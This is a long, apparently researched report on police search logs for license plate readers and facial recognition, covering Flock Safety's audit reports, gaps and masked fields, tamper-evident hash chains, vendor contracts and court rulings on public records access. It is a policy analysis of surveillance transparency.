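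Some searches don't appear in the log of the police department that requested them because another agency ran them. San Francisco banned police use of facial recognition in 2019 and Austin did in 2020, but officers in both cities asked neighboring agencies to run photos for them. San Francisco's police made at least five such requests, none of which produced a match. A regional intelligence center ran some of the searches and the Daly City police ran others, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others to do*. A department spokesman told The Washington Post that the requests violated the city's ordinance and that the department hadn't authorized them. The city did not penalize the department.

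Austin officers received the results of at least 13 searches, according to PetaPixel's *Police Are Getting Around Legally Banned Facial Recognition* (2024). After an officer in nearby Leander sent some photos, an Austin officer replied, "That's him! Thank you very much."

If an auditor asked Austin for its facial recognition log, the city could truthfully say it had none, because it had no such tool. Leander's log, if it kept one, would list the Leander officer who ran the search. The only proof of Austin's part in the search might be an email. The figures of five and 13 are therefore minimums. San Francisco's figure comes from the department's own summary for the county's board of supervisors, which could include only the requests the department knew about.

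In New Orleans, police secretly relied for two years on live facial recognition alerts from Project NOLA, a nonprofit with its own camera network, according to The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025). Any log of those alerts would probably have been in the nonprofit's system rather than the city's.

### Menus, case numbers and borrowed names

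License plate searches nearly always leave a log entry, but the entry may contain little information. In EFF's national data, about a fifth of the stated reasons were too vague to be useful. Flock's software checked only that an officer had typed something, not whether it was true or informative. Until July 2025, departments couldn't set the software to require a case number, according to The Washington Post.

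Flock's menu of offenses was meant to make the entries more consistent. Thomas (2025) explains in *Offense Type Dropdown* that it follows the National Incident-Based Reporting System, the FBI's standard categories for crime statistics. An officer has to choose at least one offense and has to type a reason if they choose "Other". Each department's administrator can remove categories unless the law requires all of them.

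The menu makes counting easier because officers who might have typed "stolen vehicle", "stolen veh" or "10851" (the section of California's vehicle code on car theft) would now all choose the same category. But the software doesn't check the choice against a case file, so an officer who is stalking someone can also choose car theft, and that false entry would be identical to thousands of accurate ones.

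Flock's screenshot of the menu of search reasons included "City Planning/Traffic Analysis", which isn't an offense. Van Pelt, in *"Official Police Business Only" Now Covers City Planning*, objects that older Flock contracts allowed the system to be used only for gathering evidence in criminal investigations. That objection is fair where such a contract still applies. But if officers are going to search for that purpose anyway, an accurate label helps reviewers, because officers would otherwise have to choose a crime or "Other".

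A case number is easier to verify, but the field may not contain one. The police in Raleigh, North Carolina, accept a case number, a warrant number, a dispatch number or some other "uniquely identifiable number", according to the City of Raleigh. A supervisor there may know which kind it is, but an outsider who reads "25-01187" doesn't know whether to ask for a police report, a warrant or the record of an emergency call.

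The username in a log can also be misleading or masked. The Indianapolis officer who allegedly tracked an ex-wife through a colleague's account left the colleague's name in the log. The network audit of Dunwoody, Georgia, contains 606 searches from August to December 2025 by an organization called "Flock Intelligence", with the user, filters and case number masked. Have I Been Flocked's *Who Is Flock Intelligence?* concludes that a private party was carrying out long-term surveillance, partly because searches for armored trucks recurred every month. That is possible, but a company testing software that finds vehicles by description might also repeat a search for something so distinctive. Dunwoody's police can't settle the question from their own log because the user is masked.

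The log also has no dedicated field to record that an officer is searching on someone else's behalf. In June 2025, agents from Homeland Security Investigations and other agencies emailed police mailing lists asking for someone to run a Flock search for them, and officers from several departments in western Washington did so. UWCHR, which cites the police watchdog blog DivestSPD for this account, found signs of similar requests in the logs. A user in Renton had entered a special agent's name as the reason for three searches. Users in Tukwila and Puyallup had entered "USPIS", the initials of the US Postal Inspection Service. If an officer picks an offense from the menu and leaves the optional text blank, the log won't show that the search was for another agency.

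### Renton's 91 partners and 6,511 networks

A log entry can be complete and still conflict with a police department's other records. In Renton, Washington, the police department's sharing report listed 91 organizations that had given it access to their cameras, but its audit log showed searches across as many as 6,511 networks. The University of Washington Center for Human Rights (UWCHR) found the same kind of mismatch in all but two of the departments whose records it compared.

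The likely reason is that Flock has two search tools. Have I Been Flocked? explains that the ordinary search covers cameras that other agencies have shared directly, while the lookup tool covers a statewide or national pool once an administrator opts in. The sharing report lists only direct relationships. If Renton had joined the national pool, both the 91 and the 6,511 could be correct.

UWCHR couldn't confirm that Renton had joined. Some released logs have a column for the type of search, which would show whether the widest searches came from the lookup tool. But the organization audit gives only the number of networks in a search, not their names, so it doesn't show whether the 6,511 networks included private companies' cameras. They may have, since a sharing report from Yakima's police department listed 92 Lowe's hardware stores.

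Flock Safety didn't explain the mismatch in its reply to UWCHR's report. Renton's police chief paused all outside access and told residents there was no indication that anyone had misused Renton's data (Schuldt, 2025). Pausing access was sensible, but the reassurance doesn't mean much, because the audits don't record what a search returned. They could hardly have shown whether outside agencies had obtained Renton's data, let alone misused it.

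Two reports on the same sharing settings can differ. Yakima's police had two lists, both dated May 19, 2025, of the agencies they shared data with. One included Border Patrol and Homeland Security Investigations and gave 6:03 p.m. that day as the time sharing with them began. The other omitted both agencies. Perhaps someone produced the shorter list that afternoon, before the sharing began, in which case both lists were accurate when made. A log of every change to the settings would resolve this and show who made the change.

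Someone who compares the settings with the log can find serious problems. In Mountain View, California, the police chief or a designee was supposed to approve every agency with access to the cameras. In January 2026, the city announced that a statewide setting on 29 of its 30 cameras had let in agencies that nobody there had approved. About 250 agencies had run roughly 600,000 unauthorized searches over more than a year, according to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026), a civilian oversight body.

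Mountain View's police regularly audited their Flock system but mostly looked at searches by their own officers, according to Mountain View Voice's *Amid immigration crackdown, Mountain View discovers unauthorized access to license plate data* (2026). The network audit should have included searches by outside agencies, and a clerk could have checked those agencies against the approved list in an afternoon. The newspaper had requested records the previous July, which the police chief said helped prompt a deeper review. The city's statement describes the review as the department's initiative and mentions the request only as happening around the same time.

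### Missing months

The same review found that federal agencies had searched one Mountain View camera between August and November 2024. The City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026) says Flock "did not retain records for that time period" and so couldn't determine whether the searches had returned any license plate data.

This seems to contradict Flock Safety's statement to New Mexico legislators in 2025 that its audit trail was available indefinitely. But the city could still name the agencies that had searched, including an Air Force base in Virginia and federal firearms investigators in Kentucky, so some record of the searches must have survived. The lost data probably showed what the searches found.

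Towns will increasingly differ in how long they keep the data. Flock's new default is seven days, but the Post reports that departments can extend this to as long as a year if an elected official or governing body approves. Officers can also preserve data for a particular case. An auditor who looks into a suspicious search after two months might be able to repeat it on one town's camera data but not another's.

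Logs from neighboring departments often cover different months, even when nobody has deleted anything. The University of Washington Center for Human Rights had network audits from 21 Washington agencies for which it considered its data complete, but no month appears in all 21. Kittitas County's audit covers only July 2025, while those from Prosser and Yakima stop in May. Border Patrol's searches peaked in July and August, but only seven of the logs include any part of August.

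A simple ranking of these agencies by Border Patrol searches would therefore be misleading. UWCHR identified searches from May 9 to August 24, but Prosser's log could contain at most about three weeks of them. Most of these gaps probably result from when the request was made or which period a clerk chose to export. A second request could fill them if the agency still had the records, though Napa's failure to produce three years of logs shows that this may not work.

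### One search in three logs

Logs from several departments can be difficult to combine, even when they cover overlapping months. *Have I Been Flocked?* shows this with the searches of one agency, which appear in logs that 65 other agencies released. In those logs, the officer's name is usually cut short, but sometimes it is complete and sometimes a code replaces it. In at least some of their releases, 59 of the agencies left the reason for the search visible, 37 the case number and only 26 the license plate.

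The invented example below shows how the search that Marsh of Harrow Falls ran for a stolen car might appear in logs from three of the towns whose cameras it covered. Corley is on the West Coast, and its log uses local time. The audit fields that UWCHR describes don't include the last column.

| Log released by | Search time | User | Reason | Shared search identifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
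| Aldine | 11:52 p.m. | J. Marsh | stolen vehicle | 8K2F-61 |
| Brook Hill | 11:52 p.m. | User 5e1c | stolen vehicle | 8K2F-61 |
| Corley | 8:52 p.m. | Masked | Masked | 8K2F-61 |

A researcher who adds up the rows gets three searches, although Marsh ran only one. Matching the rows by username fails because each log shows the user differently. Matching by time links the first two rows but misses Corley's. If a colleague of Marsh's had run a different search in the same minute, merging every Harrow Falls search from 11:52 would also count both searches as one.

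With a shared identifier, the system would create a random code when Marsh started the search and copy it into every log that recorded it. The researcher could then count each code once and get the right number of searches, even if every other field was masked. The codes would also help show how much of the record was missing. The organization audit records that Marsh's search covered 6,104 networks, so someone with three copies of the entry would know they had only a small part of the record.

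But the code would also make redactions easier to undo. If Aldine masks the plate and another town masks the name, anyone with both logs could recover both. Reporters already do this by matching times and agency names, but the code would make it quick and nearly certain. A regulator could avoid this by collecting the full logs, removing the duplicates and publishing only the counts.

One vendor's identifier wouldn't connect its logs to another's. Flock's menu uses categories adapted from the FBI's, so Marsh's search might be "motor vehicle theft". The closest incident type in Axon's Draft One would be "property crime". Flock identifies a search mainly by the plate and perhaps a case number, while Axon's log lists the officer, the officer's IP address and the evidence files behind the draft. Anyone following the stolen car from the camera to the AI-written report would need the case file to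 link the two logs.

Retention rules also differ. California's SB 524 requires police to keep the Draft One log for as long as they keep the report, but the state's license plate reader law sets no retention period for search logs. A state that wanted compatible records would have to specify the identifiers, time format, offense codes and retention period in law, since a vendor has little reason to make its logs compatible with a competitor's.

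### How a tamper-evident log works

Flock describes its audit entries as permanent, but outsiders have no easy way to check that nobody has deleted one. A tamper-evident log makes this possible. It relies on a hash, a short digital fingerprint that a standard formula calculates from text. Changing a single letter of the text gives a completely different hash. With a modern formula such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find another text with the same hash.

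Here is how the system would build a log of three searches. Real SHA-256 hashes are usually written with 64 characters, but four are enough for this example.

1. The system writes entry 1 and calculates its hash, 4c1f.
2. It writes entry 2, includes 4c1f in it, and calculates a hash of the whole entry, 9ab3.
3. It writes entry 3, includes 9ab3 in it, and calculates the hash 77d0.

If an officer with access to the database deletes entry 2, entry 3 still contains 9ab3, but the entry before it is now entry 1, whose hash is 4c1f. The two don't match, so a checking program reports a break at that point. If the officer instead changes the reason in entry 2 from "personal" to "stolen vehicle", the hash of entry 2 changes and no longer matches the 9ab3 in entry 3.

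*OmniEye* (Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system built with the police department of Rochester, New York. The system uses AI to describe body camera footage in 30-second clips and links the descriptions in a chain of hashes. A second chain records each correction an officer makes, with the officer's identity and the time, without overwriting the original. The experiment tested how well the AI sorts footage but did not test whether an insider could defeat the log.

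An insider with full control of the database could defeat a chain that is kept entirely inside the police department. They could delete entry 2 and recalculate every hash after it, leaving a shorter chain with no breaks. They could also delete the newest entries, since nothing after them would fail to match. OmniEye keeps all its data on the agency's own equipment, so it might have this weakness unless someone outside the agency holds a copy of the hashes.

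A simple remedy is for the system to send its latest hash to the city auditor each night or publish it on a website. If the auditor has 77d0 on file and the department's log no longer contains that hash, someone has changed the log. Publishing the hash wouldn't reveal the officer, the plate or the reason.

A hash chain can also work under laws that require deletion, such as Virginia's two-year limit. The system would delete the old entries but keep the hash of the last deleted entry as the new starting point. Redaction is harder to handle, because the hash covers the whole entry and a reader with a redacted copy can't recalculate it. Someone with access to the full log would have to run the check and report the result.

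Nobody seems to have shown that police or Flock secretly deleted entries in the cases that outsiders have uncovered, though a deletion from an ordinary log may leave no trace. This suggests that tamper-evident logs would solve a less common problem than vague reasons or missing months. If Marsh types "stolen vehicle" while looking for a former partner, a tamper-evident log will preserve the false reason. It also can't record a search made in another system. If Leander's police had kept a tamper-evident log of every face search, it would still have named only the Leander officer, and the request from Austin would still have been in an email.

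## Who controls a log that a private company holds?

Police officers type their searches into Flock's software, but Flock stores them on its own servers. The software produces an audit report when someone at the department opens or exports it. A department that has never exported the report may have no copy, and some records officers in Washington state didn't seem to know how to get one, according to UWCHR. Flock can also change what the report includes for every customer at once.

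### Who owns the data on paper

The $225,000 contract between Flock and Everett, Washington, divides rights in a typical way (City of Everett, 2024). The city owns its "Customer Data", and Flock gets an "irrevocable, worldwide license" to use that data to provide the service but promises not to sell it.

In February 2026, Flock's standard terms became more favorable to the company. Stanley (2026), of the American Civil Liberties Union, compared them with earlier versions. Customers still owned their data, but Flock now had the exclusive right to control the "method, timing, format, and medium" of their access to it. The company's license became perpetual, so it would outlast the contract. Flock also dropped its promise not to sell data, and customers had to take disputes to private arbitration under Georgia law. The clause on format probably matters most to anyone who wants a log, because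 a city could own every entry and still receive only the version Flock chose to provide.

Flock Safety's *Flock Provides Terms & Conditions Update* defends the new terms as simpler, describes the choice of Georgia law as standard practice for a company based there, and offers to accommodate customers with legal constraints. By August, the company had conceded that some of its contract language "has confused the public" about who owns the data (Flock Safety's *Flock Guardrails Address LPR Privacy Concerns and Police Transparency*). It then revised the terms again. They now rule out selling customer data and treat unauthorized sharing as a breach of contract, according to Flock's chief legal officer (Haley, 2026, *Building on Trust*). Haley's list of the main changes doesn't mention the clause on format, so that clause may still apply.

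Secure Justice graded seven Northern California agencies' agreements with Flock on six problems:

- Flock's freedom to share local data with third parties
- Perpetual, irrevocable licenses
- Flock's reuse of aggregate data for its own business
- Limits on Flock's liability
- Vague definitions that could let Flock reclassify data
- Changes to the platform without the city's approval

No agreement earned an A. Elk Grove and the Placer County sheriff each got a B, Napa got a C, Lakeport got a D, and Fort Bragg, Oroville and Rocklin each got an F. Auburn produced no contract, and Grass Valley and Rohnert Park produced only parts of theirs.

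These grades are a poor guide to who searched the cameras. Out-of-state and federal agencies made 16.7 percent of the outside searches in Elk Grove, which got a B, but only 0.85 percent in Rocklin, which got an F. This can happen because an administrator can open or close sharing in the software without changing the contract. None of the six problems directly concerns public access to the log, although vague definitions and unilateral changes can both affect it.

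### "Therefore no records exist"

Washington's Public Records Act covers records that an agency has "prepared, owned, used, or retained". When UWCHR requested logs in 2025, Sedro-Woolley replied that it had never run either of Flock's audits, "therefore no records exist". Arlington, Everett, Kent, Medina and Tukwila refused to release their network audits, arguing that the audits weren't public records and that the cities had never reviewed them.

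UWCHR set out to appeal these refusals. Kent's answer, the only decision on an appeal that its report includes, came the same day. Kent's assistant city attorney, Todd (2025), went through each part of the legal test:

- Kent hadn't prepared the network audit, because Flock generates it from other agencies' searches.
- Kent didn't own the audit, because its contract assigns this kind of data to Flock.
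- Kent hadn't retained the audit, because it stays on Flock's servers and nobody at the city seemed to have downloaded it.
- Kent hadn't used the audit, because its police never looked at it.

The point about ownership is hard to reconcile with Flock's statements. Its chief executive wrote in June 2025 that each search stays "in the audit trail of every agency whose camera was included". Flock Safety's *Customers Own and Control Their Flock Data* (2026) tells customers they own their data "from collection through deletion". The city could therefore tell a requester in Kent that the log belongs to Flock, even though Flock says the data belongs to the city.

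The point about use is more worrying, because it gives police departments a reason not to check who has searched their cameras. If Kent's police opened the audit to look for misuse, the city would lose part of its argument for keeping the audit secret. According to RANGE Media, a news outlet in Spokane, lawyers for some departments have advised against running audits because the public could request the results.

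Kent's reasoning also doesn't support Sedro-Woolley's refusal to release its organization audit. Todd accepted that a city helps prepare that report, since its officers make the searches.

In emails that van Pelt published, a lawyer who appears to have been advising the city of Prosser proposed telling a requester that audit logs "are not a record yet", but added, "i think we're on thin ice". The lawyer also noted that cities have to retrieve data from a database when someone asks for it. Flock had encouraged the "not a record yet" argument by telling police, at the start of its guide to records requests (last updated in September 2025), that they don't have to create records.

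Other cities that use the same software under the same state law released the report. The Daily Herald's *Judge denies request to exempt Flock footage from Public Records Act* lists five that gave the newspaper their network audits: Lake Stevens, Lynnwood, Marysville, Mill Creek and Mukilteo. Everett and Arlington refused to release theirs.

### What the Washington courts decided

Three Washington courts considered whether Flock's images are public records after an Oregon resident, Jose Rodriguez, requested camera footage from several cities. Stanwood and Sedro-Woolley argued that data in Flock's cloud wasn't a public record, according to EFF. In November 2025, a Skagit County judge ruled against them. 404 Media's *Judge Rules Flock Surveillance Images Are Public Records* quotes the judge's finding that "an agency does not have to possess a record" for the law to apply. The ruling weakens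 Kent's argument that the audit isn't a public record because it is on Flock's servers, though the case didn't specifically address network audits.

The Daily Herald's *Snohomish County judge rules Flock camera footage is public record* (2026) describes two conflicting rulings. In February 2026, a Snohomish County judge sided with Rodriguez against Everett, partly because the city had chosen where to put the cameras and used them for government business. A Pierce County judge had reached the opposite conclusion in December, calling footage that an agency hadn't kept "transitory". That reasoning would be harder to apply to the logs, which Flock describes as permanent.

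No appeals court resolved the conflict. The legislature exempted the footage in March, and Everett then settled with Rodriguez for $25,000, according to The Daily Herald's *Everett settles Flock records case for $25K* (2026). Stanwood and Sedro-Woolley asked the appeals court to dismiss their appeal.

For audit logs, the new law probably matters more than the rulings. It requires agencies to obtain and keep the vendor's copy of the log, so a Washington city can no longer easily claim not to have it. Cities in states without such a rule can still try that argument.

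### A Boulder driver asks for pictures of his own car

In December 2025, William Freeman asked the Boulder, Colorado, police for every image their Flock cameras had taken of his vehicle. A records supervisor replied that searching for them would violate department policy and the city's contract, under which police could use the system only for criminal investigations. The supervisor later told Freeman that the city wasn't denying his request, because it did "not possess responsive documents". Boulder County District Court's *Order Denying Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026) reproduces the exchange.

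Freeman sued. The city cited a 1999 Colorado Supreme Court decision to argue that it didn't have to create a record for him. Judge Michael Kotlarczyk rejected that argument on November 18, 2026, explaining that Freeman had "sought to search a database, not create one" (Roberts, *Judge*, 2026). He compared the search to pulling documents from different file folders. On the contract, he wrote that a government "may not, by contract, evade its statutory obligations".

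The order only denied the city's motion to dismiss the case. Kotlarczyk took the facts in Freeman's complaint as true, as judges do at that stage. The claim also concerns images, not audit logs.

The reasoning could still help someone who asks for a log, because Flock stores the entries before anyone exports them. A request for a redacted log might be harder to win. According to Kotlarczyk, the request in the 1999 case would have required an agency to build a database without the confidential information. A city might argue that its full log is too sensitive to release and that a version without the plates would be a new record.

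### Flock removes fields from the network audit

In December 2025, Flock executive Chris Colwell sent police customers two emails about public access to their search logs. *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup* (van Pelt, 2025) quotes both. In the first, Colwell mentioned a rise in records requests and a website that had begun collecting the released searches. Colwell acknowledged police concerns about officer safety, investigations, "community perception" and compliance with state law.

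In the second, Flock announced that network audits would no longer include officers' names, the plates they searched for, vehicle descriptions or the free-text reason for each search. Flock said the change was meant "to protect active investigations and ensure officer safety". It promised redaction tools for 2026 and suggested that agencies consider sharing their cameras only within their own state until then.

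Flock was responding to a real problem, since some police departments had released logs without redacting license plates and exposed details of other departments' investigations, according to 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error*.

The table continues the example of Marsh, the invented Harrow Falls officer. It compares what police in Aldine, one of the towns whose cameras the search covered, could see before and after the change. It combines Colwell's announcement, sample rows published by HaveIBeenFlocked and the later switch to a menu of offenses.

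| Field in Aldine's network audit | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User | J. Marsh | Hidden |
| Agency | Harrow Falls Police Department | Harrow Falls Police Department |
| Search time | October 14, 2025, 11:52 p.m. | October 14, 2025, 11:52 p.m. |
| Time frame | Past 30 days | Past 30 days |
| Networks and cameras searched | 6,104 and 81,350 | 6,104 and 81,350 |
| Plate | ABC1234 | Hidden |
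| Reason | stolen vehicle | Offense type from the menu |
| Case number | 25-01187 | 25-01187 |
| Filters | Plate state: Ohio | Hidden |

Van Pelt's main objection is that Flock hid these fields from the police as well as the public. Aldine's police could once have noticed that one Harrow Falls officer had searched for the same car forty times. Now they would see those forty searches mixed in with every other Harrow Falls officer's. They can still call Harrow Falls and ask about a case number, but they couldn't work out from the audit which one to ask about.

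Colwell's announcement covered only network audits, so Harrow Falls should still have the officer's name and the plate in its organization audit. Since only Harrow Falls could discipline Marsh, the change does limited harm to internal discipline. It does much more harm to outsiders, who had been using one town's network audit to check other departments. In the new format, the Washington logs that exposed the Texas abortion search wouldn't have included the sergeant's words.

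Flock could have protected investigations without removing so much. It could have given police the full audit and masked only the copies they exported for the public, or replaced each name and plate with a consistent code. Van Pelt says the redaction software behind HaveIBeenFlocked has fewer than 1,000 lines of code and can process millions of records in seconds on a small laptop.

Hiding whole columns also missed some of the most sensitive material. Van Pelt found that someone had pasted a report on a fatal hit-and-run, including the defendant's name and date of birth, into the case number field, which Flock left visible. He suggests limiting text fields to 420 characters, which would keep out long reports but not a name and date of birth.

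The change seems to affect old entries too, because the rows HaveIBeenFlocked published include searches from 2024 with the same fields masked. Flock may still have the originals. Flock Safety promises in a fact sheet that user IDs and search reasons are "kept permanently", which could be true even if police can no longer see them in the network audit. A regulator or court with the power to demand the full entries from Flock could get them only if the company hid the data rather than deleting it.

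The public versions of the logs have also become less informative. By December 2025, according to HaveIBeenFlocked, Flock's transparency portals showed "redacted" instead of the codes that had stood for officers' names, so readers could no longer tell which searches came from the same officer.

On December 19, Flock also added a clause to its terms that makes customers cover its losses from claims about how those customers share data, as far as the law allows. If a driver sued Flock over a town's careless release of a log, the town might have to pay the company's costs, which gives a cautious clerk another reason to redact heavily.

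### The takedown notices

Flock also tried to get HaveIBeenFlocked taken offline. Most of the details come from the site itself, though 404 Media also reported that Flock had threatened the site's creator by going after its web hosts. HaveIBeenFlocked's *Flock's Censorship Gambit Fails at Cloudflare (Part V)* (2026) describes complaints that a company called Cyble filed on Flock's behalf. On December 16, 2025, Cloudflare, which then hosted the site, put a phishing warning in front of it. The site moved to Hetzner, a German host, and Cyble complained to Hetzner the next day.

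The complaints alleged phishing and trademark infringement. According to van Pelt's *Flock and Cyble Inc. Pile on the Allegations*, a later notice to Hetzner called the site "an immediate threat to public safety".

Cloudflare lifted its restriction on January 8, 2026. It also found insufficient evidence that the site had broken Cloudflare's rules on sensitive personal information, citing a message in which Flock had told customers that such websites were using public records that agencies had released. Hetzner hadn't announced a decision by early February, and the site remained online.

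Flock had used trademark law against a critic before. It sent a cease-and-desist letter to DeFlock, a site that maps the cameras, and claimed that the site's name damaged Flock's brand. EFF's *Anti-Surveillance Mapmaker Refuses Flock Safety's Cease and Desist Demand* (2025) argues that the law Flock cited exempts noncommercial use and criticism.

The safety concern about HaveIBeenFlocked is reasonable, because a searchable collection of plates could help someone find out whether the police are looking for them. But accusing the site of phishing didn't address that concern. Removing the site would have left the same files with the agencies that released them and everyone who had requested them, and people like Marci Bakely would have lost an easy way to check their own plates.

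### Is a search log a trade secret?

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The source code of Flock's plate-reading software could easily qualify, since a rival could use it to build a similar product. Details of how Flock trained its models might qualify too.

Courts can still grant conditional access to such material. In *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey murder case, prosecutors relied on DNA software called TrueAllele, whose maker said the source code was a trade secret. In 2021, an appeals court ruled that the defense's expert could examine the code under a protective order, which limits who can see the material and how they can use it.

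Flock has a much weaker case for keeping a list of police searches secret than for keeping its source code secret. A competitor would learn almost nothing useful from knowing that Marsh looked for a stolen car. Marsh, not Flock, wrote the reason for the search, and Flock sent copies of the entry to thousands of agencies, any of which might have to release it. Flock has a better argument for keeping secret the criteria its software uses to flag abnormal searches, because it designed them.

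A contract can still make a log look like company property. In a separate agreement for Flock's drones, the City of Everett accepted that data "based on the usage of" Flock's services is the company's confidential information. Read literally, this could include a record of when police flew a drone and why. A clerk might therefore refuse to release the record and leave the requester to sue, even though calling it confidential doesn't make it a trade secret or override a records law.

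Some contracts also give Flock time to object. If someone asks Johnston, Iowa, for information that the contract treats as confidential, the city must notify Flock and give it at least ten days to go to court. Grafton, Wisconsin, must give Flock "reasonable prior notice". Van Pelt argues that the Iowa clause is probably unlawful because it hands Flock part of the city's duty to answer requests promptly. This seems overstated, because a judge would decide whether to block the release. The delay is still a problem, especially if the requested log contains no trade secrets.

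### Contract terms that would secure access

Everett negotiated unusually good terms with Flock on public records. The city decides what the law requires it to release, doesn't have to notify Flock, and can publish the contract at any time. Disputes about confidentiality go to a local court instead of one in Georgia.

Yet Everett still refused to release its network audit, because nobody at the city had opened it. Permission to disclose a log doesn't help if the city can leave the only copy with the vendor. A stronger contract would include these terms:

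- The city owns its logs, including entries for outside searches of its cameras, whether or not anyone has exported them.
- The vendor sends the city a complete copy every month in a format that people can search and sort.
- The vendor can't remove or mask fields without the city's written consent.
- The city can answer records requests without notifying the vendor.
- The vendor hands over the full log before the contract ends.

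The monthly copy would be the most valuable of these because it would disprove the claim that no record exists. If the city had been keeping copies, it would also have kept its older entries intact when Flock changed the audit in December 2025.

Larger governments have a better chance of getting such terms. Fort Bend County, a large county near Houston, accepted Flock's standard terms only "subject to the changes herein" in its *Agreement for Flock Safety Platform* (2024). The small city of Monroe, Washington, signed an order form that accepts the terms on Flock's website. Flock's older order forms referred to an attached agreement, according to HaveIBeenFlocked's *Trojan Contracts*. Haley says that changes to the online terms apply to customers whose agreements refer to those terms, but don't alter negotiated contracts.

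Even Fort Bend's leverage was limited. Its agreement includes a "Sole Source Letter", a document governments use to justify buying from one company without competing bids. A county that has accepted that only Flock can meet its needs can't easily threaten to switch to another company.

A small city can still refuse to sign, and Flock's revisions in August 2026 suggest that the company responds when enough customers and critics object. But a state law is more dependable than bargaining city by city. Flock's standard terms now link to separate terms for each state, so a legislature that required monthly copies of the full log could get them for small cities like Monroe as well as large counties like Fort Bend.

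## On what grounds may a government refuse to release its logs?

A police department that has a complete copy of its log can still refuse to release it. State and federal public records laws allow agencies to withhold a record, or part of it, on legal grounds called exemptions. The agency normally has to show that an exemption applies, and it usually has to release whatever remains after it removes the exempt parts. A reason to withhold license plate numbers therefore doesn't justify withholding the whole log.

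Few courts have ruled on the search logs of license plate readers. A Massachusetts judge did so in September 2026, after the state police had cited several of the usual grounds for refusing to release them.

### Six years of requests in Massachusetts

Massachusetts has no statute on license plate readers. In 2020 its highest court warned that, with enough cameras in enough places, the readers' records of past movements would amount to a search under the constitution. The ACLU of Massachusetts began requesting records that May, and in October it asked two state agencies for their search logs. In December the State Police temporarily stopped using the readers because the system had recorded some wrong dates and times. In a memo, the state warned against relying on the times in five years of data without other evidence.

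The ACLU sued the two agencies in December 2022. The agencies replied that the State Police held the database, so the ACLU had to file a new request and, in November 2023, a new lawsuit. The ACLU of Massachusetts' *Consolidated Statement of Facts and Responses* (2026) sets out this history, which the State Police didn't dispute.

ACLU of Massachusetts' *Plaintiff’s Memorandum in Opposition to Defendant’s Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) objects to a wait of about six years for an answer that state law requires in ten business days. The six-year figure is fair to the state as a whole but somewhat unfair to the State Police, because the request before the judge dated from August 2023. That request covered where the cameras were and who had searched the database, how often and why, but it excluded plate numbers.

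The State Police relied on three exemptions:

- One for security records such as blueprints and threat assessments, which lawmakers passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001
- One for investigatory materials
- One for internal personnel rules and practices

They dropped the third in March 2026, when they submitted their first detailed evidence, an affidavit by Lieutenant Ryan Walczak, who coordinates the plate readers. Walczak said that people carrying weapons or explosives could plan a route around the cameras if they knew the locations. The State Police also argued that a terrorist could learn from the logs whether officers were looking for them.

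Judge Keren Goldenberg ordered the release of the camera locations and the logs on September 2, 2026. Suffolk Superior Court's *Memorandum of Decision and Order on Parties' Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that the less a record resembles the examples in the statute's security exemption, the more evidence of danger the agency needs to withhold it. Goldenberg found that the locations bore little or no resemblance to blueprints, and that the logs didn't resemble any of the examples.

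The judge called the scenario of terrorists avoiding the cameras "possible, but speculative". The cameras stand in plain view, and a public website claims to map 1,172 of them. The state's highest court had already named two bridges with cameras. The State Police also hadn't identified any pattern in the logs of their searches that would help a terrorist escape.

The ruling is a clear win for the ACLU, but it depends partly on how little evidence the State Police offered. An agency that could point to particular searches and explain the danger of disclosing them might have a stronger case. A trial court's decision also doesn't bind other judges. Because the ACLU had dropped its request for the plate numbers, the released log may not show whether an officer kept searching for the same car.

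WHMP's *A new court ruling could provide more transparency into license plate surveillance* (2026) reported on September 7 that it was unclear when the State Police would release the records. No appeal had been publicly reported by early December.

Police in Springfield, Massachusetts, released their Flock logs much faster under the same records law. The ACLU requested the logs in September 2026 and published its findings on November 13. In *Flock data from Springfield show why we need clear, enforceable state guardrails*, Crockford and Pattichis (2026) count more than 9 million searches by outside agencies, including 201 by Border Patrol accounts in May and June 2025. Springfield officers had also run searches related to protests. A requester in Massachusetts may wait weeks or years, depending on which agency has the log.

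### An open investigation

The strongest of the usual objections is that release could harm an open investigation. Exemption 7(A) of the Freedom of Information Act lets federal agencies withhold law enforcement records if releasing them could reasonably be expected to interfere with enforcement proceedings. Massachusetts exempts material that police have to compile out of public view if releasing it would probably harm law enforcement so much that disclosure would be against the public interest.

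Suspects who find their own license plate in a log learn that the police are interested in them. They can then hide the car, destroy evidence or leave town. The unredacted logs that 404 Media reported on have already exposed many active investigations.

Courts often accept this objection for ordinary case files. In *Bougas v. Chief of Police of Lexington* (1976), the highest court in Massachusetts let police withhold their own reports and letters that citizens had sent them. In a later case over FBI materials, the court held that some of them qualified for the exemption and sent the rest back to a lower court, according to FindLaw's text. The exemption protects the prosecution's case before trial and people who speak to the police in confidence, as Gaziano (2024) explained for the same court in a dispute over a fatal police shooting.

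A search log contains much less than a case file. It usually has no witness statements, and if the police remove the plate number, a suspect has little chance of recognizing the entry. Goldenberg accepted this reasoning but allowed police to withhold entries temporarily, case by case, if releasing them would reveal a case before trial. The State Police hadn't said that any entry in their log concerned an open investigation.

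In 2017, California's Supreme Court rejected a related claim, that the license plate data police collect is an investigative record. According to EFF's summary, the court reasoned that police collect the plates of millions of law-abiding drivers "indiscriminately". The ACLU and EFF had asked the Los Angeles police and sheriff for a week of the data. A lower court had treated the data as investigative records and also found that the harm of releasing it outweighed the public benefit, according to the ACLU of Southern California.

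But the justices also found that the raw data would reveal too much about drivers' movements, and they sent the case back for a decision on whether the agencies could release an anonymized version.

The ruling may help California police withhold their search logs. A camera photographs everyone, but an officer who looks up a plate is usually investigating someone, so a log entry is arguably closer to an investigative record than a photograph is. Under another California decision, *Williams v. Superior Court* (1993), the exemption for investigative records continues after a case ends, so a department could try to withhold an entry about a stolen car long after the case has closed.

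### Police techniques

Exemption 7(E) of the Freedom of Information Act lets federal agencies withhold law enforcement techniques and procedures, as well as guidelines for investigations if releasing them could reasonably be expected to help people get around the law. Courts disagree about whether agencies must also show that risk to withhold techniques and procedures. The exemption could cover a log held by Border Patrol. It doesn't apply to city police, but many states have a similar exemption.

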